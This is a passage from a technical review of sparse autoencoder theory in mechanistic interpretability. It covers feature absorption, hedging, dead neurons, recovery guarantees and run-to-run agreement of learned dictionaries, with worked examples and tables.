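If the bias lets this neuron fire on only 0.1% of activations, the atom appears in 0.1% of all activations but in about 6% of those on which the neuron fires, which is about 60 times as often. The reconstruction gradient then moves the neuron towards an average of the activations on which it fires. This resembles the repeated averaging of Christie and colleagues.

The proof by Chen and colleagues is similar. It uses a wide network to obtain good starting neurons, treats the scores as approximately Gaussian, and then tracks how a neuron's alignment grows from step to step. The wide network thus replaces the close start used by Nguyen and colleagues.

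Chen and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation as the first SAE training algorithm with a recovery guarantee, though Nguyen and colleagues had earlier proved a local guarantee for tied autoencoders. The new proof is for a simplified version of the algorithm, without the grouping used in the language model experiments. In those experiments, on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Group Bias Adaptation matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This suggests that the method is practical, but the guarantee applies only if the activations follow the assumed model.

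### Merged features and dead neurons

Ordinary SAEs often have neurons that respond to several unrelated features and others that never fire. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute both problems to the shape of the loss function. Their framework allows separate encoder and decoder weights. It also covers transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once.

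They also assume that features rarely appear together, and replace the loss by a sum over single features:

Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖aᵢ − Dσ(Waᵢ)‖²

Here D is the learned decoder, and Mᵢ is the probability that feature i appears alone times its average squared coefficient. The true loss differs from this sum by at most m²p²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues state the result for p up to 1/m, but at p = 1/m the bound equals C and is useless. So mp must be far below one, as in the theorem of Cui and colleagues.

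When the pattern of which neurons fire for which features is fixed, each code is a linear function of W. The loss is then convex in W and in D separately but not in both together, as in classical dictionary learning. Changing the pattern changes the formula, so Tang and colleagues call the loss piecewise biconvex. A partial minimum is a point where neither changing D alone nor changing W alone within the pattern can lower the loss.

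The example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights M. One neuron has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (0.5, 0.5), and the other neuron is dead. Each feature produces the code 1 and the reconstruction (0.5, 0.5), so the total loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Changing only this atom or only its codes cannot reduce the loss. The dead neuron receives no gradient because it never fires.

The example depends on the equal weights. If the first feature has twice the weight of the second, the best atom moves to (0.67, 0.33), and the best codes for that atom are 1.2 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second. Repeating the atom and code updates moves the atom towards the first feature alone, and no merged minimum exists.

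This contradicts the general theorem of Tang and colleagues, under which a partial minimum exists for every achievable pattern that divides the features among the neurons and merges at least two features. The theorem's proof omits a factor from the gradient with respect to W. Merged minima exist, however, when the atoms overlap positively. For example, with weights of 2 and 1 and atoms at 60° to each other, the shared atom settles 15° from the first and 45° from the second, and the neuron responds to both.

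The connection with dead neurons does not depend on the faulty step. If the features are divided among at least m neurons and one neuron represents two of them, some neuron must represent none. Restarting dead neurons in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly can let training escape this arrangement. Tang and colleagues tested restarts on Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 atoms, and the SAEs with restarts reached a lower final loss. The test could not show whether their atoms were any closer to the network's features.

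Zero loss does not guarantee recovery in this framework either, even with as many neurons as features. An autoencoder with encoder rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and decoder atoms (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33) reconstructs the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly, but neither atom matches a feature. A strict limit of one active neuron per input would rule this solution out.

Tang and colleagues also address feature absorption, in which a neuron for a general concept stops firing on one special case. A neuron for "dog" might fire on every breed except border collies, which have a neuron of their own. They prove that if an encoder can make one neuron fire on every breed, another encoder can move one breed to its own neuron. The proof lowers the original neuron's weights until the weakest breed falls below the firing threshold, then adds a neuron for that breed. This shows that absorption is possible,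 but not that training favors it. Their argument linking absorption to partial minima relies on the theorem with the missing factor.

One experiment measured feature recovery by training SAEs with 16,000 atoms on synthetic data with 768 dimensions and 1,000 features, about ten of them active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder row had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

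| SAE | Features recovered | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |

The best of 16,000 random directions would have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given feature, so the ReLU SAE barely improved on chance. TopK recovered every feature when allowed k = 32 atoms per input, but only 87% when allowed 128. TopK did well even though mp is about 10 in these data, which violates the theory's assumption by a wide margin, so SAEs can succeed outside the proven conditions.

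The proposed fix, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some neurons to directions the experimenter already knows. It raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. Anchoring supplies part of the dictionary, which makes the problem slightly more like compressed sensing.

### Which assumptions can one check?

The table compares these results with the guarantees for a known dictionary. Here "SAE width" means the number of atoms the experimenter gives the SAE.

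| Result | Dictionary | Are m and k known? | What it establishes | Starting point | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | known, often chosen by an engineer | m is; an upper limit on k is enough | exact code without noise, approximate code with noise | any | every sufficiently sparse activation |
| Rangamani and colleagues | unknown, low coherence | both; the bias depends on k | correct support, small gradient | very close to the truth | random codes, with high probability or on average |
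| Nguyen and colleagues | unknown, low coherence | both; the step size depends on m/k | approximate dictionary | within about 1/log d per atom | infinitely many random codes |
| Cui and colleagues | unknown, no positive overlaps | SAE width at least m; k is effectively 1 | exact codes for single features | not analysed | random codes as mp goes to zero |
| Chen and colleagues | unknown, may be overcomplete | a wide SAE and target firing rates take their place | all features, for data from the model | supplied by the width of the SAE | random sparse codes |
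| Tang and colleagues | unknown | SAE width at least m | description of the loss, no guarantee of recovery | not analysed | random codes as mp goes to zero |

An experimenter can verify everything about the SAE itself, such as its width, its firing rates and whether its weights are tied, but not the assumptions about D. The theorems require the coherence of the true atoms, and an experimenter can compute only that of the learned ones. The true number of features and the distance between the starting weights and the true dictionary can't be measured either.

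The assumption of one active feature at a time is an exception, because it can be tested on the raw activations. If it held, the activations would lie on m lines through the origin after subtracting the constant offset, if there is one. Two activations with the same active feature would be parallel, and a TopK SAE with k = 1 and enough atoms could reconstruct all the activations. In Vompa's experiments, a TopK SAE with 32 active atoms explained only 70% of the variance of CLIP activations. A poor dictionary could account for some of the unexplained variance, but an experimenter can also test for parallel pairs without training an SAE.

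## What is learned when the data do not fit the sparse model?

Suppose a network stores the time of year as a point on a circle, so that each activation is a vector of length 1 in a plane and every angle is equally common. These activations contain no sparse features, but an SAE trained on them still returns a dictionary. If the dictionary has n atoms spaced evenly around the circle, any activation is an exact combination of at most two of them, and the ℓ1 norm of its code is at most 1/cos(π/n). This bound is 1.41 for 4 atoms, 1.08 for 8 and 1.02 for 16, so the loss keeps falling as the dictionary grows. With 12 atoms, each one is active for about two months of the year, and a person reading the examples could easily label one of them "January".

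Compressed sensing avoids this problem by taking the sparse model x = Dz as given. An SAE fits a sparse dictionary to whatever activations it receives, so its atoms reflect both the network and the training objective. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and concludes from good reconstruction that the features in the code "must also be present in the input activations". But on the circle, where reconstruction is perfect, the 12 atoms are present only in the sense that they add up to the activations.

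### Which atoms can share an optimal dictionary?

Dorrell works out what an optimal dictionary must look like for any data, whether or not sparse features produced them. The objective is the average over activations of

‖x − b − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

with non-negative codes and atoms of length 1. There is no encoder, so the amortisation gap plays no part.

Take two atoms, a_p and a_c, with cosine similarity c. We can change them slightly without changing any reconstruction:

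1. Tilt a_c towards a_p by replacing it with a_c + ta_p, for a small t. Rescaling the new atom to length 1 raises its coefficient from z_c to about (1 + tc)z_c.
2. Lower z_p by tz_c, because the tilted atom now supplies that much of a_p.
3. Where a_p was off, step 2 would make its coefficient negative. To prevent this, add tM to z_p on every input, where M is the largest value that z_c reaches while a_p is off, and subtract tMa_p from the bias b.

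The average ℓ1 norm changes by t(M − (1 − c)·mean(z_c)). If this is negative, the loss falls and the original dictionary was not optimal. Every optimal pair therefore satisfies

M ≥ (1 − c)·mean(z_c)

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition. If each is active with coefficient 1 on 5% of inputs, M is 1 and the right-hand side is at most 0.1, whatever the angle between the atoms. But if a_c is active only when a_p is, M is 0, and the condition fails unless c = 1, in which case the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an atom that is active only when another is.

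Tilting all the other atoms at once gives the general condition. For each atom a_p, the values of (1 − c)·mean(z_c) for every other atom form a vector. This vector must be a weighted average of the codes on inputs where a_p is off, which means it lies in their convex hull.

### How a general feature loses its special cases

Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0, 0) and adds (0, 1, 0) for labradors and (0, 0, 1) for poodles. The labrador direction appears only with the dog direction, so the true dictionary cannot be optimal. Another dictionary keeps the dog atom but replaces the other two with (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

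| Input | Activation | ℓ1 norm, true dictionary | ℓ1 norm, rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| another breed | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| labrador | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| poodle | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

In the rival dictionary, the atom that looks like "dog" does not fire on labradors or poodles. This is feature absorption, which Tang and colleagues showed to be possible, and the table shows why it lowers the objective. If every dog in the data is a labrador or a poodle, the dog atom never fires, and the general feature has split into its special cases. The rival atoms are never active together, so they meet Dorrell's condition.

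Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and gave an earlier proof for two features. Their proof lets the absorbing atom grow longer than 1, which overstates the saving on each labrador as 1 instead of 0.59, but the conclusion also holds for atoms of length 1. They also trained SAEs on four orthogonal features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but learned the absorbed dictionary when one feature appeared only with another.

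A looser hierarchy also causes mixing. When the specific feature appeared alone in 5% of its occurrences, the neuron for the general feature still fired on joint inputs, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The true dictionary meets Dorrell's pair condition here, but that condition is necessary, not sufficient. Tilting the specific atom toward the general one by t lowers the penalty on joint inputs in proportion to t, while the error on the rare solitary inputs grows only as t². Some tilt therefore always lowers the total loss, and the best tilt in this example is about 19λ when λ is small.

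In Google's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a neuron that seems to detect words starting with S. It does not fire on "short", but a neuron for that word does. The atom for "short" has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe learned for "starts with S", but its neuron fires about five times as strongly as the general one usually does. Removing the atom's contribution sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything except the part along the probe direction had no significant effect. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

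The opposite can happen when several special cases are active at once. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k active members of one family and a penalty of λ for each active atom. If each member adds a part of its own with squared length α², separate atoms cost kλ, while one shared atom costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared atom is cheaper when λ > α²k/(k − 1). (They call this outcome absorption too, although here the general atom replaces the specific ones.)

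Training may not reach any of these optima. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic nested features and found that none recovered the features completely and none merged them. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the median best cosine similarity between learned atoms and true features was 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. Knowing the optima explains a tendency of the objective, but it is not enough to predict what a particular trained SAE contains.

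### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pair condition on a public SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 Small on web text. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to activations from other layers.

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
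|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

At layer 8, English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One kind of atom responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires almost everywhere, so atoms for ordinary grammar fire only when it does. On the English training text, the foreign-word atom was almost always off when those grammar atoms fired.

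The absence of violations on the training data is weaker evidence than the 14 million pairs tested would suggest. An atom active on 0.5% of tokens has a very small average activation, so a pair passes if the atom fires at normal strength without the other on a single token. Even an atom nested inside another 99.9% of the time would usually pass. The table also suggests that the pair test is less sensitive than reconstruction error, which roughly doubles at layers 7 and 9 without any violation.

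### Too few atoms

An SAE may have fewer atoms than the network has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this case, starting with a single neuron and two orthogonal features.

Suppose the second feature appears in 20% of the inputs that contain the first, and never without it, so the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Without a bias term, the correct atom (1, 0) has an average squared error of 0.20, while an atom along (1, 0.24) has an error of 0.15. The trained SAE learned such a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A larger ℓ1 penalty did not help, because mixing in the second feature does not make the neuron fire more often.

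The other cases depended on how the features were related:

- When they were independent, the atom was correct, but the bias pointed along the second feature.
- When they tended to avoid each other, the atom acquired a negative amount of the second feature, again whatever the penalty.
- When they were positively correlated but each could appear alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 atoms and trained it on 250 million more. They also trained a copy without the new atoms on the same tokens. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that the new atoms now represent, the old atoms should shift along the new atoms' directions. They shifted more along these directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was strongest at 4,096 atoms or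 fewer. But random directions may be too low a baseline, because learned atoms tend to point where activations vary most, and ordinary differences between two training runs may do the same.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few atoms to reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption but worsen hedging, because those atoms act as a narrow SAE.

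### Too many atoms

When two atoms are active for an activation x, a single atom along x − b can reproduce x equally well with a smaller ℓ1 norm. Given enough atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray from b that contains activations. Dorrell shows that activations within λ of b need no atom, and that for small λ the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In a test with 30 atoms and points arranged in a cross, only four atoms were active, one for each arm.

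Real activations rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so in the limit the dictionary has close to one atom per activation. Even in much narrower dictionaries, the L1 penalty favors atoms that combine features. If "red" and "triangle" are orthogonal features of strength 1, the penalty for a red triangle is 2 with separate atoms and 1.41 with an atom of its own. Splitting can therefore continue past the true number of features.

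Dorrell proves that a one-dimensional quantity needs one atom if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. This fits the pairs of opposite atoms, active on 10% to 50% of inputs, that researchers have found in SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs disappear when the encoder allows negative coefficients.

### The wrong number of active atoms

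Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the average number of active atoms, treating any sufficiently low number as equally good. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* on 50 correlated but orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average.

| Active atoms allowed | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every atom mixed several features |
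| 11 | the true features |
| 18 | many correct atoms, and some mixtures |

They also limited the true dictionary to five active atoms. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so a plot of error against sparsity would rank the true dictionary below the incorrect one that the SAE learned.

The cause is again correlation. When the code is allowed too few atoms, it has to leave out some active features, and an atom can reduce the resulting error by including a little of whatever usually accompanies its own feature. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, an SAE limited to 1.8 active atoms moved away from the true dictionary even though training started there. Atoms took on positive amounts of positively correlated features, negative amounts of negatively correlated features, and none of uncorrelated ones. The paper's theorem predicts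 mixing if two features ever appear together, but it omits the bias, which can stand in for the average of the features left out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right number of active atoms from the dictionary itself, since mixed atoms overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms was lowest at the true number. In SAEs with 32,768 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply below about 200 active atoms, and classifiers that used only a few atoms also performed best near 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms.

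This estimate is rough. For Gemma the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and a limit of 750 active atoms seemed too high for some atoms and too low for others. The best number of active atoms also depends on the width. With only 25 atoms for the 50 synthetic features, the atoms were cleanest when about 7.6 were active, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. An experimenter with the wrong m therefore cannot just aim for the true k.

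### The geometry that an encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) examines the region of activation space in which a neuron fires. For a neuron to respond to only one concept, the concept has to fit that region.

| Encoder | Region where a neuron fires | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
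| TopK | a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin | concepts differ in direction and all need the same number of atoms |

A cluster of activations surrounded by other clusters breaks the first assumption, because any half-space that contains it also contains some of its neighbours. Hindupur and colleagues built such data in two dimensions and scored neurons by F1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU neurons scored 1 on an outer cluster, but no more than 0.5 on an inner one.

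A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU, which can use more atoms for some inputs than for others, reached 80% for nearly all the clusters.

The researchers then designed an encoder, SpaDE, for these two difficulties. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and turns the distances into a few non-zero coefficients that sum to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, which is unsurprising on data of the kind it was built for. It also assumes that distance separates concepts. These experiments treat concepts as mutually exclusive clusters, whereas x = Dz describes several features added together. They are better evidence of how encoders behave when the sparse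 model is wrong than of recovery when it is right.

### Real features or products of the method?

An imperfect atom may still be useful or correspond to something real. For example, an absorbed labrador atom does detect labradors. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports interpretable physical features inside a weather model, and such findings can guide research even if the dictionary is not unique. Changing a mixed atom can also change the network's output, because the atom contains directions that the network uses. This is why the atom for "short" had a large effect on spelling. So neither a clear label nor a causal effect establishes that the network has a separate feature in that direction.

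A pattern that every optimal dictionary must show is not evidence about the network. Dorrell applies this to splitting. An optimal dictionary cannot contain nested atoms for "dog" and "labrador", so their absence from an SAE does not suggest that the network lacks hierarchies. Nested activity between learned atoms does not prove that the network has a hierarchy either. *Tree SAE* (2026) found a supposed child atom that fired only when its parent did but represented an unrelated concept. The parent was firing at a spuriously low level.

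Changing the method while keeping the network fixed is more informative. When an encoder that allows negative coefficients removes the pairs of opposite atoms in Gemma 2, the pairing must come from the non-negativity constraint, although the dense quantity behind it may well be a property of the network. On the circle, the same check would show that the number of "months" changes with the width of the dictionary.

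Another approach keeps the method fixed and removes the structure being tested. Zhang and colleagues look for directions shared among the atoms for real word families, such as "fruit" and the names of different fruits, and do the same for randomly assembled families as a comparison. They choose their statistic on one set of families and test it on others. If a shared direction were just as strong in the random families, it would not be evidence that the network groups the related words.

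The most direct evidence comes from the absorption study, which used a probe to find a direction for "starts with S" without using the SAE. Removing that direction from the "short" atom removed the atom's effect on spelling. The network was therefore using a general first-letter direction on "short", and the SAE method caused its general neuron to miss the word. This test requires a labelled concept, so it cannot check atoms for concepts that nobody has labelled.

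## Do separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same dictionary?

Comparing two SAEs requires no labelled concepts. Researchers train the same SAE twice, from different random starting weights, and check how well the two dictionaries agree.

If two runs had both recovered the network's true dictionary, their atoms would be identical up to order, so if the atoms differ, at least one run has failed. Matching atoms don't show that either run succeeded, because both minimise the same loss on the same data and can learn the same wrong dictionary. In the example of dogs, labradors and poodles, an ℓ1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary, so two runs that minimised the loss perfectly would learn the same wrong atoms.

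Most studies count two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. Such a match almost never occurs by chance in 768 dimensions, where the highest cosine among thousands of random directions is only about 0.15. But different atoms can also match if they share a large component. The true labrador atom (0, 1, 0) and the absorbed one (0.71, 0.71, 0) have a cosine of 0.707, as do the two poodle atoms, so the true dictionary and the absorbed one count as a complete match.

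### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They called an atom shared if its encoder row and decoder column had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

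Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. That percentage fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and the curve they fitted levels off above zero.

Atoms without a counterpart in another run can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. So we can't infer from a good description that another run would find the same atom.

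Agreement was lower for wider SAEs and for TopK SAEs with more active atoms. It increased with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also warn about comparing Google's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Google initialized all of them with the same seed, so atoms may match across layers partly because they had the same starting values.

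### Why another study found more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should routinely report run-to-run agreement, and that high agreement is achievable. For TopK SAEs on the same model, Pythia-160M, they found an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms. This figure is an average similarity rather than a share of atoms, but the difference in scoring explains only part of the gap, since 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

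| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Activations | output of one MLP layer | residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs |
| Score | share with cosine of at least 0.7 in encoder and decoder | average cosine of decoder atoms |

The narrower dictionary favours agreement, while the shorter training reduces it. Selection probably also raises the figure, because Song and colleagues trained each type of SAE with many settings and reported the one with the highest agreement. The 0.80 therefore reflects careful tuning and is higher than an ordinary SAE will show.

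The two studies also rank the designs differently. Song and colleagues found more agreement between TopK SAEs than between ReLU SAEs, which had many atoms that almost never fired. Such atoms match badly and lower the average. Rare atoms also matched worse within the TopK SAEs, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common.

On synthetic data, the same researchers could compare agreement with actual recovery. Both scores average the cosines of matched atoms.

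| True features | SAE atoms | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the 80 surplus atoms have no true counterpart and differ from run to run. They lower agreement but do not affect the recovery score, so two runs can disagree even though each contains nearly all the true atoms. Runs were very unlikely to agree on a wrong dictionary here, because the features appeared in random combinations and nothing in the data favoured an absorbed or mixed dictionary.

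Song and colleagues also argue from Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem that TopK SAEs should agree. Their argument requires exact reconstruction, a data set with k(m choose k)² specially chosen activations, and an encoder that recovers every k-sparse code exactly. The rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues shows that no TopK encoder can recover every k-sparse code exactly when the dictionary is overcomplete and k is at least 2, so the theorem can't explain the 0.80.

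### Atoms that fail to reappear, and an untrained network

With many runs, one can estimate how likely each atom is to appear again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active at a time. About 52% of the atoms had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

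Removing the stable atoms damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms fired less often and responded mostly to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Although individual unstable atoms did not reappear, the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on 32-dimensional synthetic data, where 80 features had their own directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 atoms in one plane, the dictionary's spark is at most 3, so the uniqueness theorem gives no guarantee. Some disagreement between runs may therefore arise because the data do not determine certain directions, and a better optimiser could not find them.

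The same study trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable atoms fell sharply and most atoms were unstable, though automatic descriptions of the atoms still scored well. This control rules out the SAE's training procedure alone as the cause of the agreement between runs, but every run could still make the same mistake on a trained network's activations.

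### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Even if two runs learn the same dictionary, their codes can differ, as Walter Nelson, Theofanis Karaletsos and Francesco Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose a dictionary contains a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), along with the rival atoms from the earlier example, b₁ = (0.894, 0.447) and b₂ = (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 1) then has two exact 2-sparse codes with no atom in common: one unit each of a₁ and a₂, or about 0.75 units each of b₁ and b₂. More generally, for any k of at least 2 and at least k + 2 atoms, there is a dictionary for which every k-sparse encoder that uses the plane containing these four atoms has an alternative with identical reconstructions and different supports, though the alternative may need negative coefficients.

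The theorem does not establish that SAEs learn such dictionaries, so the researchers also measured codes directly. Two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average matched cosine of 0.813. But for the same input, the overlap of their supports (shared active atoms divided by all atoms active in either) was only 0.398. Each code had 40 active atoms, so about 23 were shared. Imperfectly matched atoms account for some of this difference, so the overlap does not measure only the ambiguity of the codes.

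### Restricted isometry on the supports that occur

Since nobody can check the RIP for every set of atoms in a large dictionary, Nelson and colleagues require it only where the SAE needs it. Take the codes of two activations, and let S be the set of atoms active in either. Their approximate RIP requires ‖Dz‖² to lie within a factor of 1 ± δ of ‖z‖², for some δ below 1, but only for codes z that use no atoms outside S, and only for sets S that occur in the data. Their main theorem takes two SAEs that both satisfy this condition, along with several others:

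- For every atom, some two supports in the data share only that atom, and any two atoms sometimes appear in supports that do not overlap.
- Within each support, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region with positive volume.
- Activations have bounded length, and the coefficients of each code are the least-squares fit on its support.
- The reconstruction error is at most ε for essentially every activation, where ε is small enough.

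Then the two dictionaries and their codes agree approximately, up to order and sign, and the differences shrink to zero as ε does. The proof is a noisy version of Hillar and Sommer's subspace matching, starting from k varied activations that have the same support within each SAE.

When the researchers formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, because the varied activations must also share a support in the second SAE. The version above adds this condition, and Lean now checks the main argument in a form without probabilities.

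How small does ε have to be? The proof requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

where ζ measures how varied the codes are. Even in the best case, δ = 0, this gives ε ≤ ζ/152 for k = 40. If activations have length 1, ζ is then at most about 1, so the error must stay below about 0.007. The TopK SAE on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, which is a typical error of about 0.4. TopK encoders also do not compute least-squares coefficients. The theorem therefore identifies what helps two runs agree, but it doesn't cover SAEs like these.

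The result also covers only agreement between learned dictionaries. Its conditions apply to the learned codes, and a dictionary with feature absorption might satisfy them. The researchers say explicitly that they cannot claim to have recovered the dictionary that generated the data.

### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, with their signs, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. Their iSAE adds a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together:

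R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i≠j} (aᵢ · aⱼ)², summed over pairs of atoms in S

To save computation, S is the 2k atoms with the largest scores for one activation, rather than the combined supports of two activations. For comparison, 80 random directions in 768 dimensions give an R of about 79/768, or 0.10. The TopK SAE on Pythia had an R of 0.183, which the penalty lowered to 0.114. The last variant, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with five LISTA-style steps.

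The synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had the same number of atoms. The table gives the average cosine similarity of matched atoms and the overlap of supports for pairs of runs.

| SAE | Atoms, synthetic | Supports, synthetic | Atoms, Pythia | Supports, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
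| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, most of the improvement in the atoms came from allowing negative coefficients. The true codes were normally distributed, so about half of their coefficients were negative, and a TopK SAE with non-negative codes cannot represent those. The multi-step encoder then improved the codes. Orthogonal matching pursuit on the AbsTopK dictionaries had already raised the overlap of supports from 0.487 to 0.914, so the one-step encoder was the main limit on recovering the supports.

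The gain did not carry over to Pythia. The full model reconstructed the activations best, with an error of 0.148 against 0.166 for plain TopK, but its runs agreed with each other less than TopK's did. The result was the same on the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the main obstacle but acknowledge that 4,096 atoms may be too few. If the activations do not fit a 40-sparse model with that many atoms, there may be no single best dictionary for a stronger encoder to find.

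### Do larger SAEs keep the same atoms?

The comparisons so far mostly involve SAEs of equal width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what should happen as the width grows if a network builds its activations from a fixed set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly Az, where A has M atoms and z is non-negative and K-sparse. They also assume the lower bound in the RIP, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2K-sparse v and some constant γ > 0.

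Their uniqueness theorem applies if every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients. Compare A with any rival dictionary that fits every activation exactly and satisfies the same kind of condition:

- A rival with M atoms and K active ones must be A itself.
- No rival can use fewer than K active atoms.
- A rival with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active ones.

Hillar and Sommer fixed the number of atoms and the number of active atoms in advance. This result lets both vary, but it does not rule out alternative dictionaries with more than M atoms and at least K active ones.

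The proof of the last point links each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. If the rival used fewer than 2K active atoms, any K true atoms would together link to fewer than 2K rival atoms. Any set of up to 2K true atoms links to at least as many rival atoms, because those true atoms are linearly independent. Together, these two facts make it possible to pair all M true atoms one-to-one with rival atoms, so the rival must have at least M atoms.

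Real SAEs are probably too small and never exact, so a further theorem covers dictionaries with m < M atoms whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. Every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

is then approximately recovered, where C does not depend on m or M. A larger m shrinks T(m), so the guarantee covers a growing set of the most common atoms. The SAE must use the correct K, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other one.

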